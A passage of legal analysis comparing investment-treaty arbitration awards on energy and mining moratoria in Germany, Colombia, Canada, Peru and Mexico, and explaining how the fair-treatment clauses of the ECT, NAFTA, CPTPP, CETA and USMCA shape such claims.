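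*Strabag et al. v. Germany*, an article in the *European Investment Law and Arbitration Review*, describes the reform as replacing existing rights to obtain permits with tenders. Those rights explain how an applicant could win. In most permit systems an applicant can expect only a proper decision, but the old German rules left the agency less room to refuse. The Constitutional Court referred to a "statutory claim" to approval, though it added that the legislature had been free not to grant one. A developer who applied first and had a suitable site had something closer to an entitlement than the quarry owners in *Bilcon*, who had to persuade a review panel.

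The tribunal valued the projects by comparing them with similar ones that developers had sold. The Constitutional Court had also considered the market for such projects but gave it no legal weight. This difference in approach accounts for most of the gap between a refund of survey costs and an award of hundreds of millions. A buyer of an early-stage project pays for the chance of a profitable wind farm as well as for the surveys, and when the site is free, that chance can be worth far more than the work done so far. NERA, the consultancy that advised the investors, reports that the award was broadly consistent with its own assessment.

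Market prices have an advantage over profit forecasts because they already reflect the risk that the permit or the cable never comes. However, they also included the value of a public site that the state was giving away, and it is debatable whether an investor should be compensated for losing that value. The public could have had the benefit of the site from the beginning, and the tenders were partly meant to recover it.

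Reports of the award give two totals. STRABAG's *Contingent assets*, a note to its accounts, states the damages as €241 million plus 3% interest a year. Sullivan (2025), in *Germany Faces €334M Wind Energy Arbitration Award In DC*, reports that the subsidiaries asked a Washington court to enforce €334.5 million. If the difference is all interest at 3%, it represents between 11 and 13 years, depending on whether the interest compounds:

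€241 million × (1 + 0.03 × 12.9) ≈ €334 million

€241 million × 1.03^11.1 ≈ €334 million

Counting back from early 2025 gives a date between 2012 and 2014, so the tribunal probably dated the loss from the first step of the reform rather than from the 2017 act that formally ended the applications.

The case page *Strabag SE, Erste Nordsee-Offshore Holding GmbH and Zweite Nordsee-Offshore Holding GmbH* records that Maria Chiara Malaguti, the arbitrator Germany appointed, dissented in part.

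Germany asked the tribunal to correct the award and to suspend enforcement in the meantime. *Germany Trends and Developments* (Nacimiento, Gayer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tribunal refused the suspension because it had no power to grant one, and that Germany began annulment proceedings in August 2025.

### *Mainstream v. Germany*

Mainstream applied in June and July 2008 for consent to build three North Sea wind farms called Horizont, with about 226 turbines and a capacity of 1.13 gigawatts. It challenged both steps of the reform and sought €353 million. Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026) reports that the tribunal unanimously rejected the whole claim.

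The award of May 13, 2026, excerpted in Transnational Dispute Management's *Mainstream Renewable Power Ltd and others v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026), deals separately with four alleged commitments. Mainstream inferred one from the German framework as a whole. The other three were alleged specific commitments to grant consent, to connect the wind farms to the grid and to provide economic incentives. None led to liability.

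The sources of these supposed commitments were weak by the standards of earlier cases. They included the government's 2002 offshore wind strategy, which promoted the industry in general terms, as well as general laws on renewable energy, planning and the electricity industry, and draft rules and guidance. As with the Spanish tariffs, the incentives were in a law open to every producer, but the Spanish investors had built and registered their plants, while Mainstream had only applications.

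The argument about consent was the strongest of the four, because the first-come rule gave an early applicant a real advantage. But consent was worth little without a grid connection. The Constitutional Court had found in the 2020 case that even a wind farm with a permit was not close to being built if it had no prospect of a connection. A promise of payment for electricity depended on both consent and a connection. Mainstream's projects would therefore have had the value it claimed only if all three commitments held.

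The tribunal acknowledged at the start of the award that the changes had deprived Mainstream of "almost any value" in its initial investment, but it found no expropriation. Antolín Fernández Antuña, the arbitrator Germany had appointed, wrote separately that the state had lawfully used its power to regulate in the public interest. He also argued that without a breach of fair treatment there could be no expropriation. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a government can take a company's land openly, courteously and for a good reason and still owe compensation.

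### The 2025 decision on jurisdiction

Germany had tried to stop the *Mainstream* case in its own courts. It relied on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which held in *Achmea* (2018) that investors from one EU country cannot use treaty arbitration against another, and later extended this to the Energy Charter Treaty. A Berlin court refused Germany's request, but in July 2023 the Federal Court of Justice reversed that decision and declared the arbitration inadmissible.

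The investors complained to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the ruling against them violated their legitimate expectations. In a decision published on September 18, 2025, the court declined to admit the complaint because they had not sufficiently substantiated any violation of their rights, according to the English text on italaw. The decision did not address whether the wind reform was fair, and it did not protect any reliance on the old rules.

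WilmerHale's *Between EU Law and International Commitments* (2025) explains that the Federal Court of Justice had accepted that its reading conflicted with the ICSID Convention, which lets each tribunal decide on its own jurisdiction. The Constitutional Court doubted that EU law required this conflict, since Germany could have raised its objection with the tribunal instead. But it did not find the ruling arbitrary, and it can overturn other courts' rulings only on constitutional grounds.

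After its hearing, the *Mainstream* tribunal received this decision, the *Strabag* award and the International Court of Justice's climate opinion. A majority still accepted jurisdiction, with Fernández Antuña dissenting on that point.

The 2020 order seems to have had more influence on the merits, at least on him. He described the purpose of the wind act as expanding wind energy "through more effective provisions", nearly the Constitutional Court's phrase. Both sides could use the order, which confirmed that Germany had breached its own constitution, but only in what the judges called a "marginal area". Germany had since corrected the defect. An investor could still argue that a treaty gives more protection than the constitution, as the *Strabag* tribunal evidently thought.

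### Do the facts explain the German split?

The stage of permitting does not distinguish the two cases well. The Strabag companies in the constitutional complaint had no permits, and the *Mainstream* award also describes a developer waiting for consent. However, the Constitutional Court's press release on the 2025 decision mentions a permit already granted, and if that is right, the company with the more advanced project lost.

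Timing does little to distinguish the two groups either. Mainstream filed its applications in 2008, and the companies in the constitutional complaint surveyed their sites between 2009 and 2011. Both therefore committed themselves under the old rules, before the 2012 amendment. Although they could not have known what the 2017 act would contain, both could have seen that a system without grid planning was unlikely to last.

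The amount spent may matter more. Mainstream claimed almost 150 times the costs it had submitted for reimbursement. A tribunal might find it hard to accept that a company that had spent a few million euros had lost €353 million. But the companies in the constitutional complaint had also spent only several million euros on each project, so Strabag's projects probably had a similar imbalance between cost and value.

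Both cases involved the same treaty and the same two German laws, but the tribunals gave different legal weight to an unfinished application. The *Strabag* tribunal treated the investors' position under the old framework as something the state could not remove without compensation. The *Mainstream* tribunal, which had read the *Strabag* award and was not persuaded by it, treated the reform as a change the state was entitled to make.

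The climate opinion, which had also appeared in the meantime, probably explains little. Strabag and Mainstream were building wind farms, so a state's duty to prevent climate damage does not obviously favor either side. Germany could argue that the tenders would expand wind power faster, and the developers could argue that Germany had delayed their projects for years.

*Mainstream* seems the better decision on the framework as a whole. Germany had never told these developers that it would keep the first-come system, and it protected the projects that were closest to completion. The *Strabag* award is more convincing on the years after 2012, when the agency neither granted nor refused developers' applications. A state that has decided to abandon a system should tell applicants so before they spend more. On that view, compensation should be the money they wasted during the delay, which is much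 less than the market value of a project.

### The ban on mining in Colombia's páramos

In its 2020 order, the German court contrasted wind permits with mining permits. It has treated mining permits as property because they give the holder an exclusive right to extract minerals and become their owner. All three Colombian companies received no compensation, even though their mining titles, or contracts to acquire them, might make them appear better placed than the German wind developers.

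Páramos are wetlands and grasslands above the tree line in the northern Andes. They store water. The Santurbán páramo in northeastern Colombia supplies water to the city of Bucaramanga and also lies over gold. Colombia began to ban mining in páramos in 2010, but took years to decide where the ban applied and to whom.

- In February 2010 the Colombian Congress prohibited mining in páramos, with an exception for projects that already had an environmental license.
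- In 2011 the Constitutional Court struck down that law because the government had not consulted indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities, but postponed the effect for two years. Another law passed in 2011 also contained a ban.
- In December 2014 the environment ministry fixed the boundary of the Santurbán páramo.
- In 2015 the Congress allowed some older, licensed projects to continue inside páramos.
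- In February 2016 the Constitutional Court struck down that exception.
- In 2017 the court annulled the boundary because the public had not had enough say, and ordered the ministry to draw a new one.

Eco Oro had the most substantial rights of the three companies. Formerly called Greystar, it had explored the Angostura gold deposit since the mid-1990s. In 2007 it signed a concession contract with the state that gave it the exclusive right to the minerals, but it could not start mining without an environmental license. In 2011 the government refused a license for an open-pit mine, and the company began planning an underground one. The 2014 boundary placed about half of the concession inside the páramo.

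The tribunal in *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021) split two to one on both expropriation and FET. The company had brought its claim under the trade agreement between Canada and Colombia, which limits FET to the minimum standard of treatment. Horacio Grigera Naón, whom the company had appointed, voted for it on both issues, while Philippe Sands, Colombia's appointee, voted against it on both. Juliet Blanch, who presided, sided with Sands on expropriation and with Grigera Naón on FET.

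The majority on expropriation accepted that Colombia had acted in good faith to protect an important ecosystem and within its police powers. A different majority, ruling on fair treatment, objected that Colombia had been inconsistent. The state had signed a concession, encouraged the company to continue and then failed for years to settle where mining could take place. Sands thought that a company exploring in such an ecosystem should have expected restrictions, and that Colombia's conduct was not bad enough to breach the minimum standard.

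The decision also bears on how tribunals treat scientific uncertainty. Experts disagreed about where páramo ends and forest begins, and the mine had not been built, so its harm could only be predicted. The tribunal did not require Colombia to prove that harm before banning mining. Colombia lost the first decision because it failed to resolve the uncertainty about its own rules, which was a task more for officials than for scientists.

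Eco Oro had asked for almost $700 million. In July 2024 the tribunal awarded it nothing, because the company had not proved that the breach caused a loss. A prompt and consistent decision on the boundary might still have prevented Eco Oro from mining the deposit, and the company would also have needed an environmental license. The investors in *Bilcon* had faced a similar problem and recovered the value of a lost chance, but Eco Oro could not establish a loss of that kind either.

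Red Eagle had bought mining titles near the town of Vetas, but it was still exploring and had no environmental license. In February 2024 the tribunal dismissed, by majority, its claim under the same trade agreement. The majority considered that titles at the exploration stage did not give the company an acquired right to mine in the páramo. Sands also sat on this tribunal, this time in the majority. The arbitrator the company appointed dissented.

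Galway Gold, later renamed Montauk Metals, had the weakest position, with a contractual interest in a mining title in the same district but no license. Its tribunal also dismissed the claim in 2024.

| Case | What the investor held | Finding | Damages before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strabag v. Germany* (2024) | Projects in the old approval system, at least some without permits | Breach of FET and expropriation, with a partial dissent | €241 million |
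| *Mainstream v. Germany* (2026) | Applications for three wind farms | No breach of FET and no expropriation, unanimous on both | None |
| *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021 and 2024) | A concession contract, no environmental license | Breach of the minimum standard by majority, no expropriation by majority | None |
| *Red Eagle v. Colombia* (2024) | Mining titles under exploration, no environmental license | No breach, by majority | None |
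| *Montauk v. Colombia* (2024) | A contractual interest in a mining title, no environmental license | Claim dismissed | None |

The Colombian awards are easier to reconcile than the German ones. Only the company with a direct contract with the state and the longest history of dealings with it won on breach. None of the three companies was entitled to start mining or recovered the value of a mine. If *Eco Oro* had ended with the 2021 decision, it would have looked like a serious threat to environmental bans. The later award shows how much can depend on proof of loss, which gets less attention because it comes last.

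### How predictable is the doctrine?

The rulings were predictable in some respects. No tribunal in either country held that an investor could expect the law to stay the same. In Colombia, no one recovered for a project that still lacked its decisive license. In 2024, a lawyer could have told a government that a general reform which protects nearly finished projects is usually defensible, and that leaving applicants without an answer for years is dangerous.

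The same lawyer could not have predicted the German awards. An applicant with a partly developed site could have received anything from a refund of some survey costs to the market price of the whole project. For a government, that range matters as much as the chance of losing. It can treat a possible award of a few million euros as an ordinary expense, but it might abandon a reform that could cost several hundred million, even if an award that large is unlikely.

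Critics can reasonably say that in such cases the doctrine amounts to the arbitrators' own preferences, and the voting gives them some support. In *Eco Oro*, each side's appointee supported that side on both issues, so the presiding arbitrator, Blanch, decided both. If Blanch had agreed throughout with Sands, Colombia's appointee, Colombia would have won in 2021 on the same facts and treaty. In *Red Eagle* the investor's appointee dissented, and in *Strabag* the state's appointee dissented in part.

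But preference alone does not easily explain the votes in either case. The *Mainstream* tribunal did not divide on the merits, and even Charles Poncet, whom the investors had appointed, agreed that Germany had breached nothing. He was not simply hostile to the claim, since he must have accepted jurisdiction over it for there to have been a majority. Blanch's two votes in *Eco Oro* are also hard to explain by a general sympathy for investors or for states. She distinguished between Colombia's decision to protect the páramo and the way it carried out that decision, a distinction most tribunals have drawn in cases about general laws.

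Judges also disagree with one another. Three levels of German courts considered whether the *Mainstream* arbitration could proceed. The first refused to stop it, the second declared it inadmissible, and the third let that ruling stand while doubting that EU law had required it. Few people would conclude from this disagreement that German procedural law is only the judges' preference.

The comparison is limited because the German courts eventually gave one answer that lower courts could follow, while investment arbitration has no appeal court that could choose between *Strabag* and *Mainstream*. An annulment committee cannot replace a poor reading of fair treatment with a better one. Both awards could therefore stand, leaving Germany liable to one developer but not the other for the same reform.

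Preference can therefore affect the outcome most when the investor's position is incomplete, as when a permit applicant is nearly entitled to approval or a concession still needs a license. The treaties do not state what such a position is worth, and earlier awards differ. A legislature can reduce the uncertainty by addressing unfinished projects in the reform itself. Germany did so for projects with a confirmed grid connection, but offered the others nothing until its Constitutional Court intervened.

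## Moratoria left open and approvals withdrawn after protest

In 2011 Ontario imposed a moratorium on offshore wind, although one developer already had a contract to supply electricity. A tribunal later held that the province had been entitled to stop offshore wind but had breached NAFTA by leaving the developer in uncertainty afterward.

### Ontario's pause on offshore wind

In 2009 Ontario began to offer producers of renewable electricity 20-year contracts at a fixed price. On August 20, 2010, a subsidiary of Windstream Energy, a US company, signed one with the Ontario Power Authority, a provincial agency, for a 300-megawatt wind farm in Lake Ontario, near Wolfe Island. No other offshore developer had such a contract.

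Windstream had to start commercial operation by May 4, 2015. As the National Law Review explains, either side could end the contract if events outside their control delayed the start by more than two years. The authority would then have to return Windstream's security deposit of C$6 million, but neither side would owe the other anything else. Windstream also still needed environmental approval and access to public land for the site.

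Within months the government had doubts. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2016) describes a public consultation on offshore wind in which two thirds of the comments were hostile. In December 2010, officials from three ministries discussed how to move away from offshore wind, perhaps keeping Windstream's project as a pilot. In January the environment minister asked how the project would affect drinking water, and his deputy could not answer. Nobody told Windstream about any of this, and it kept investing.

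On February 11, 2011, officials told Windstream by telephone that there was not yet enough science to support building wind farms in freshwater lakes. They said the project was not terminated and would go ahead once the studies were finished, and that the power authority would negotiate over the contract's deadlines and deposit. Windstream later called this a promise to "freeze" the contract. But on the same day Ontario announced publicly that it would not proceed with offshore wind. Windstream's representative had objected during the call that the public would take the announcement to mean the project was dead.

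The negotiations went on into 2012 and failed. According to Canada, the authority offered to postpone the 2015 deadline by five years and Windstream refused. Windstream proposed a solar project instead, and then a version of the wind farm run as a research project to help answer the scientific questions. Ontario accepted neither. By May 2012 the expected start had slipped more than two years past the original date, so the authority could end the contract at will and the project could no longer attract financing.

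Meanwhile, Ontario did little of the research that was supposedly its reason for stopping the project. The environment ministry drew up several research plans, but many of the studies never went ahead, some for lack of money. At the hearing, Canada's lawyer confirmed that Ontario planned no more studies.

### The breach in 2016: legal and contractual limbo

The tribunal did not fault Ontario for imposing the moratorium. It thought the province should have been more open with Windstream and that electricity prices and a coming election had influenced the decision. But it also found that concern about the science was genuine, and it could not conclude that prices and the election were the main reasons.

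The breach was Ontario's later failure to end, within a reasonable time, the "legal and contractual limbo" in which it had left Windstream. The tribunal named two ways the province could have done so. It could have finished the research promptly, written the missing rules and revived the contract, or it could have excluded offshore wind from its energy program altogether and terminated the contract in accordance with the law.

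Canada's best answer was that Windstream had turned down a reasonable offer. A five-year extension was worth something, and an investor that holds out for more should bear some of the consequences. The tribunal replied that the government had imposed the moratorium but left the power authority to negotiate without instructions, although the government had the power to give them. The tribunal seems right, because without knowing when the moratorium would end, neither Windstream nor a bank could tell whether five extra years would be enough.

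Windstream had argued that the moratorium defeated its legitimate expectations. The tribunal instead asked whether Ontario's conduct after February 2011 was unfair under the minimum standard of treatment, and found a breach on that basis. The contract and the telephone call still mattered, because they gave Ontario something specific to resolve. A developer with no contract, whose application Ontario had cancelled, would have found it harder to complain that its position was left unresolved.

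### Why it was not expropriation, and how the tribunal reached C$25.2 million

The tribunal rejected Windstream's expropriation claim because it found that Windstream had not lost substantially all of its investment. The contract was still in force, and the parties could in theory renegotiate it. The C$6 million deposit was also intact, and Windstream had not spent substantially more than that on the project, if any more.

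For the damages, the tribunal declined to forecast the wind farm's profits, because developers do not usually value a project that way before its financing is in place. IISD's *NAFTA tribunal orders Canada to pay U.S. wind power developer* sets out the method it used instead. Comparable offshore projects in Europe suggested a value of between €18 million and €24 million, and the tribunal took the midpoint and subtracted the deposit:

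€21 million ≈ C$31.2 million

C$31.2 million − C$6 million = C$25.2 million

Windstream received about 5% of the C$475 million it had claimed. Canada also had to reimburse C$2.9 million of Windstream's legal costs. Ontario paid in full in 2017, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Windstream Energy LLC v. The Government Of Canada (I)*.

The tribunal's findings on expropriation and damages are hard to reconcile. On expropriation, it treated the surviving contract as a valuable asset that Windstream still had. On damages, it deducted nothing for the contract, because it considered that any chance of reviving it ended when the tribunal issued the award. The deposit was also only about 19% of the tribunal's valuation of the project, so an investor that lost the other 81% could reasonably say that it had lost most of its investment.

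### The second Windstream award

Windstream took the first half of that reasoning as encouragement. It updated its engineering work, looked for partners and asked Ontario for talks. Its *Reply Memorial of the Claimant* (2023) quotes an email, sent days after the award, in which a senior official "strongly" suggested that no political representative of the government should speak to the company. The power authority's successor terminated the contract in February 2020, with the moratorium still in place.

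Windstream filed a second claim that December, using a temporary right to bring old NAFTA claims after the treaty ended. It now sought between C$291 million and C$333 million for the whole value of the project. It argued that a state must stop conduct that a tribunal has found unlawful, and that paying damages once does not give the state a right to continue. It also alleged unequal treatment, because Ontario had reportedly paid more than C$100 million to the owner of a cancelled onshore wind farm. Canada answered that Ontario had taken no new measure since the first award.

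Transnational Dispute Management's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026) excerpts the award of April 20, 2026, in which the tribunal ruled against Windstream on everything except jurisdiction and admissibility. The tribunal found no expropriation and no further unfair treatment, awarded nothing and left each side to bear its own legal costs.

Two reasons are clear. First, the tribunal held both sides to the 2016 award's findings of fact. Second, it held that the contract could always be terminated under its own terms and national law, provided that the agency returned the deposit, which it did. The sentence giving this second reason was missing a word, which the tribunal corrected in June 2026, according to Transnational Dispute Management. On this view, an official's telephone assurance in 2011 did not remove the right to terminate in a contract that both parties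 had signed.

The amounts Windstream had already recovered also support the result. It received C$25.2 million in 2017 and got back its C$6 million deposit in 2020. The total, C$31.2 million, is exactly what the first tribunal thought the whole project was worth. A second award would have paid for the same project twice unless the project had become more valuable in the meantime, which is unlikely because nobody was allowed to build it.

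Windstream's argument about continuing breaches is harder to dismiss. Ontario left the moratorium unresolved for more than three years after a tribunal had called the delay unfair. The second award suggests that a state is free to let a project lapse once it has paid for the harm the delay caused. That is tolerable where the first award covered the project's full value, as it did here, but it would be unfair to an investor compensated only for a few years of delay.

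### Two revocations in June 2011

In June 2011 the legislature of Quebec, Ontario's neighbor, banned oil and gas activity outright in the St. Lawrence River upstream of Anticosti Island and revoked the existing permits there without compensation. Lone Pine, a US company, lost its interest in a permit to explore for shale gas under the river and sought more than C$100 million under NAFTA. It argued that the river was never in danger because it would have drilled from the shore, deep below the riverbed.

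The tribunal in *Lone Pine v. Canada* (2022) dismissed the claim, finding neither an expropriation nor a breach of the minimum standard of treatment. The legislature had acted for a genuine environmental purpose after official studies and public debate, and Quebec had given the company no specific commitment that exploration could continue. The tribunal did not require Quebec to show that this particular permit threatened the river, although Lone Pine could argue that the ban was wider than necessary.

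Quebec had in effect taken the second of the two routes open to Ontario, outright cancellation. The comparison is limited because Lone Pine was exploring for gas it might never have produced, while Windstream had a written contract price for its electricity. Cancelling Windstream's contract outright in 2011 would have ended the uncertainty, but Ontario might have owed compensation under the contract.

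In the same month, Peru also revoked an approval, and it later lost the resulting claim. Its constitution bars foreigners from owning mines within 50 kilometers of the border unless the government declares a public necessity. Bear Creek, a Canadian company, had obtained a decree declaring one in 2007 for its Santa Ana silver project, near Bolivia. In the first half of 2011, residents of the region, many of them indigenous Aymara, protested against mining and blocked roads. The government met the protest leaders but did not give Bear Creek a hearing, and on June 25 it revoked the decree.

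The tribunal in *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017) found an indirect expropriation because Peru had withdrawn the decree that the company needed to own or develop the mine. Peru argued that Bear Creek had obtained its concessions unlawfully by having a Peruvian employee acquire them first. But the company had disclosed this arrangement when it applied for the decree, so the government had long known about it.

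Bear Creek claimed more than $500 million. The tribunal awarded $18.2 million plus interest, which covered what the company had spent. It considered the expected profits too speculative to compensate because the mine had never operated and still lacked most of its permits, and local people might never have accepted it.

Philippe Sands, who later sat in *Eco Oro* and *Red Eagle*, agreed that Peru had expropriated the investment but would have halved the damages. He thought Bear Creek had contributed to the unrest by doing too little to win the trust of the affected communities. The majority answered that Peruvian officials had known of the company's outreach and approved of it, and could not afterward call it inadequate. This addresses whether Peru could fairly criticize the outreach, but not whether the company caused part of its own loss. Sands's approach resembles the one in *MTD v. Chile*,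 and would have given mining companies a reason to take local opposition seriously before it led to protests on the roads.

These results still allow a government to respond to protests. The tribunal in the Ontario case accepted that rural opposition and an election had influenced the moratorium but still found it lawful. Peru went wrong by negotiating with the protesters and then taking away the company's rights without hearing from the company. It could have suspended the decree, put its allegations to the company and decided after receiving an answer.

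### A quarry near Playa del Carmen

An award that ICSID published on September 9, 2026, shows that a state can lose a claim over an environmental closure even when its environmental concern is plausible. The claimant was Legacy Vulcan, a subsidiary of Vulcan Materials, the largest US producer of crushed stone. Its Mexican company quarried limestone in Quintana Roo and shipped it from its own port. According to *American Mining Corporation Wins Partial Victory in Lawsuit Against Mexico* (2026), an opinion article, local communities had fought the quarry for decades, and a Mayan leader filed a brief to give the arbitrators the communities' view.

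Vulcan brought its claim in 2018, after Mexican environmental authorities closed part of the quarry. It also complained that Mexico had gone back on an agreement to open up more of its stone reserves, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico gets favorable ruling in Vulcan trade accord violation case*.

A divided tribunal ordered Mexico to pay more than $15.8 million for shutting down one operation and found other breaches of NAFTA but awarded no damages for them, according to Mealey's *Split Tribunal Awards Mining Company $15.8M In NAFTA Claim Against Mexico* (2026). The economy ministry said the damages were for the closure of a single site in January 2018 (Creamer Media, 2026).

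According to Vulcan's press release, *International Tribunal Decision Confirms Mexico Violated International Law* (2026), the tribunal found that the environmental authorities had improperly used their powers to target the company and had prevented it from defending itself properly in the Mexican proceedings. The release describes the conduct as arbitrary, lacking in good faith and transparency, and a denial of basic due process. It also gives Vulcan's own argument that at least 12 nearby quarries kept operating without the permits Mexico had demanded of Vulcan.

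Both sides declared victory. Mexico's economy ministry said that Mexico had won (El Economista, *La SE sostiene que México ganó caso contra filial de Vulcan Materials*, 2026). That description is generous because the award found several breaches, but the sum was only about 1% of the $1.529 billion, before interest, that the company had sought (SinEmbargo, *México mantiene diálogo abierto con Vulcan, asegura Economía*, 2026). Mexico had a similar result in 2024 against Odyssey, a US seabed mining company, which sought more than $1.3 billion and won $37.1 million.

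According to Vulcan, the award leaves the largest parts of the dispute unresolved. Mexico closed the entire quarry in May 2022, its forces occupied the port in March 2023, and a decree deprived the company of the use of its property in September 2024. Mexico Solidarity Media reports in *Vulcan Uses Two More Companies to Sue Mexico Again* (2026) that by late November 2026 Vulcan was challenging the award and had started a new arbitration through two other companies. The small award is therefore an unreliable measure of what the closure will eventually cost Mexico.

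### What makes a moratorium defensible

These cases and those on Colombian mining suggest what a government should do before and during a pause, though no tribunal has set out a checklist.

A government should choose its stated reason for a moratorium carefully, because the reason determines what it must do next. It can have other motives too, provided the stated one is real. Ontario named missing science as its main reason, so critics could fault it for not doing the research. If it had said that offshore wind was too expensive, it would have had no research to finish, but it would have had to decide openly what to do about a contract it no longer wanted. Similarly, a county that pauses data centers to study their water use must complete the study.

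A government need not have complete evidence when it imposes a moratorium. Ontario had only to show a real gap in knowledge. That is a sensible standard for a temporary measure, since a government that already had the answer would not need to pause. But that gap becomes a weaker excuse each year the government does nothing to close it. A government that permanently revokes an approval is safer if it already has studies, as Quebec did.

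An end date helps, though none of these tribunals required one. In *Windstream*, the government had a duty to clarify the position within a reasonable time, which the tribunal did not define in months. The project lost its chance of financing about 15 months after the moratorium began. The deadlines in an investor's contract are probably a better guide than a general figure, because the state knows them and can see when the effects of its delay will become irreversible. If nobody can predict when the research will finish, a fixed review date may be more honest than an end date. On that date, the government would publish its findings and either lift the moratorium, extend it with reasons or replace it with a ban.

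A hearing matters most when a measure targets one company, and Peru and Mexico both lost cases of that kind. Quebec was in a stronger position because legislatures do not normally have to hear every business that a general law affects. Early notice would still have helped both Windstream and the German wind developers. Ontario's silence in the fall of 2010 did not breach the treaty, but without notice Windstream spent money that it might otherwise have saved.

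The tribunal in *Windstream* awarded C$25.2 million because Ontario neglected its moratorium after imposing it, not because Ontario chose to wait for better evidence. This answers the objection that the award penalizes caution. The objection compares Ontario with Quebec, which banned an activity outright and paid nothing, and concludes that governments now have a reason to ban activities without studying them. The two cases also differ because Ontario had signed a contract with Windstream, while Quebec had none with Lone Pine.

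Projects already under contract therefore need separate treatment, and often the cheapest step is to stop the clock on their deadlines. Suppose a project would be worth $100 million on the day a moratorium ends, the chance of its ending is 20% each year, and investors discount future money at 10% a year. If the contract survives however long the moratorium lasts, the project is worth:

$100 million × 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.10) ≈ $67 million

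If the contract instead lapses after two years, only an end to the moratorium in the first or second year is of any use to the investor:

$100 million × (0.20 ÷ 1.10 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1.10²) ≈ $31 million

Suspending the deadline more than doubles the value of the project, even if the moratorium lasts just as long. Ontario could have instructed the power authority to do this in 2011, when its officials were telling Windstream that the project was only on hold. With a longer contract, the province might later have to buy electricity at a price that no longer makes sense. It could have limited that risk by setting a final date after which it would either let the project proceed or end the contract on agreed terms.

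## How treaty wording widens or narrows the claim

If Ontario stopped an American wind developer today, the developer could not bring a claim like the one Windstream won in 2016, because NAFTA's replacement gives American investors no right to claim against Canada. Most newer treaties still let investors bring claims, but leave much less room for arguments about broken expectations.

### "Stable" conditions in the Energy Charter Treaty

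Article 10(1) of the Energy Charter Treaty is unusually generous. It obliges states to create "stable, equitable, favourable and transparent conditions" for each other's investors, including fair and equitable treatment. The word "stable" lets an investor complain about a change in the law itself, as well as any broken assurance. The *Eiser* tribunal relied on that word in finding against Spain.

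The article uses international law only as a floor, since states may never give less than it requires. Dumberry found that all the tribunals in his sample treated legitimate expectations as part of this clause, though they defined those expectations narrowly.

Germany, Spain and the EU have left the treaty, but it continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. EU countries deny that this protection covers investors from other EU countries.

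### NAFTA and the 2001 note

Article 1105 of NAFTA required treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". Dumberry examined 30 awards on similar wording in other treaties, 19 of which took a position on what the phrase meant. Fifteen tribunals thought it required more than the minimum standard, and 13 of them found a breach. Four thought it meant the minimum standard, and three of them found no breach. This does not prove that the interpretation decided the cases, because a tribunal that already thinks the state behaved badly may prefer the broader reading.

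In 2001 the three NAFTA governments declared in a joint note that fair and equitable treatment requires nothing "in addition to or beyond" the minimum standard in customary international law, and every later NAFTA tribunal accepted this. Most also required misconduct that was "gross", "manifest" or "blatant". An investor whose project was halted therefore could not win just by proving that officials had encouraged the project and then changed their minds. The investor had to prove something worse, such as Ontario's years of neglect after the moratorium.

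### Defeated expectations in the Pacific agreement

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) also ties fair treatment to the minimum standard. Article 9.6 adds that "the mere fact" that a state acts inconsistently with an investor's expectations is not a breach, even if the investor loses money. Global Affairs Canada's text of NAFTA's successor, the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, contains the same sentence.

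Under this sentence, a claim based only on a defeated expectation fails, but the word "mere" still allows a tribunal to consider an assurance together with other evidence of unfairness. An investor in Tecmed's position could still argue that the agency had used the permit renewal as a pretext, and could cite the relocation agreement in support. The sentence mostly confirms NAFTA tribunals' existing practice, but makes it harder for a future tribunal to depart from it.

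### The closed list in CETA

Article 8.10 of CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the EU, replaces the general promise of fair and equitable treatment with a list of breaches: denial of justice, fundamental breach of due process, manifest arbitrariness, targeted discrimination on wrongful grounds such as race or religion, and abusive treatment such as coercion. A tribunal "may take into account" whether the state made a specific representation to induce the investment and then frustrated the expectation this created. Zhang (2024), in *Restrictive Interpretation of Investors' Legitimate Expectations*, points out that this makes expectations a factor in applying the list, whereas the EU's 2014 text with Singapore made them a separate ground for breach.

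Canada and the EU then agreed a joint interpretation that narrows the clause further. The draft in *Council Decision (EU) 2024/435* (Council of the European Union, 2024) confirms that the list is exhaustive. It also rules out an expectation if a "prudent and informed investor" would not have relied on the representation, for example because it was vague or the competent authority had not made it in writing. Metalclad's oral assurances from federal officials would probably fail this test. A measure is manifestly arbitrary only if it evidently has no rational connection to a legitimate policy objective.

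The draft also covers indirect expropriation, which requires the investor to have lost the use of its investment as completely as if its rights "had ceased to exist". A temporary measure is unlikely to meet that test, so a moratorium is much harder to challenge than a ban, at least while it is plausibly temporary.

The governments approved the text of CETA's binding interpretation in substance in February 2024, but the joint committee that runs the agreement adopted it only on March 5, 2026, according to IISD's *CETA Joint Committee Adopts Binding Interpretation to Protect Climate and Environmental Measures*. IISD says the interpretation establishes that non-discriminatory environmental measures do not breach fair and equitable treatment. The 2024 draft, however, gave climate measures a specific defense only against claims of indirect expropriation, and only if their impact was not clearly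 excessive.

CETA's wording has been tested little in practice. Global Affairs Canada (2024) noted that ten EU countries had yet to ratify the agreement, and investors cannot use its tribunal until ratification is complete. In 2023, Dumberry found no award under any closed-list clause.

### Who can still claim in North America

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, still requires the minimum standard of treatment, but most investors cannot enforce it themselves because the agreement allows investor claims only under three annexes.

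- Annex 14-C preserved NAFTA claims for existing investments, but expired on July 1, 2023. TC Energy, a Canadian company, used it to seek $15 billion from the United States over the revoked permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute critical of such claims, describes the US defense that the annex did not cover measures taken after NAFTA had ended. The tribunal accepted this defense in 2024 and dismissed the claim. President Biden had revoked the permit in January 2021, about six months too late for a claim.
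- Annex 14-D covers disputes between American investors and Mexico, or Mexican investors and the United States. It allows claims for discrimination and direct expropriation, but not for unfair treatment or indirect expropriation. The investor must first sue in the national courts and either get a final decision or wait 30 months.
- Annex 14-E gives those same investors the full range of claims if they hold, or are connected to, a qualifying contract with a national authority. The contract must concern oil and gas, power generation, telecommunications, transport or certain infrastructure. A contract with a state or province does not qualify.

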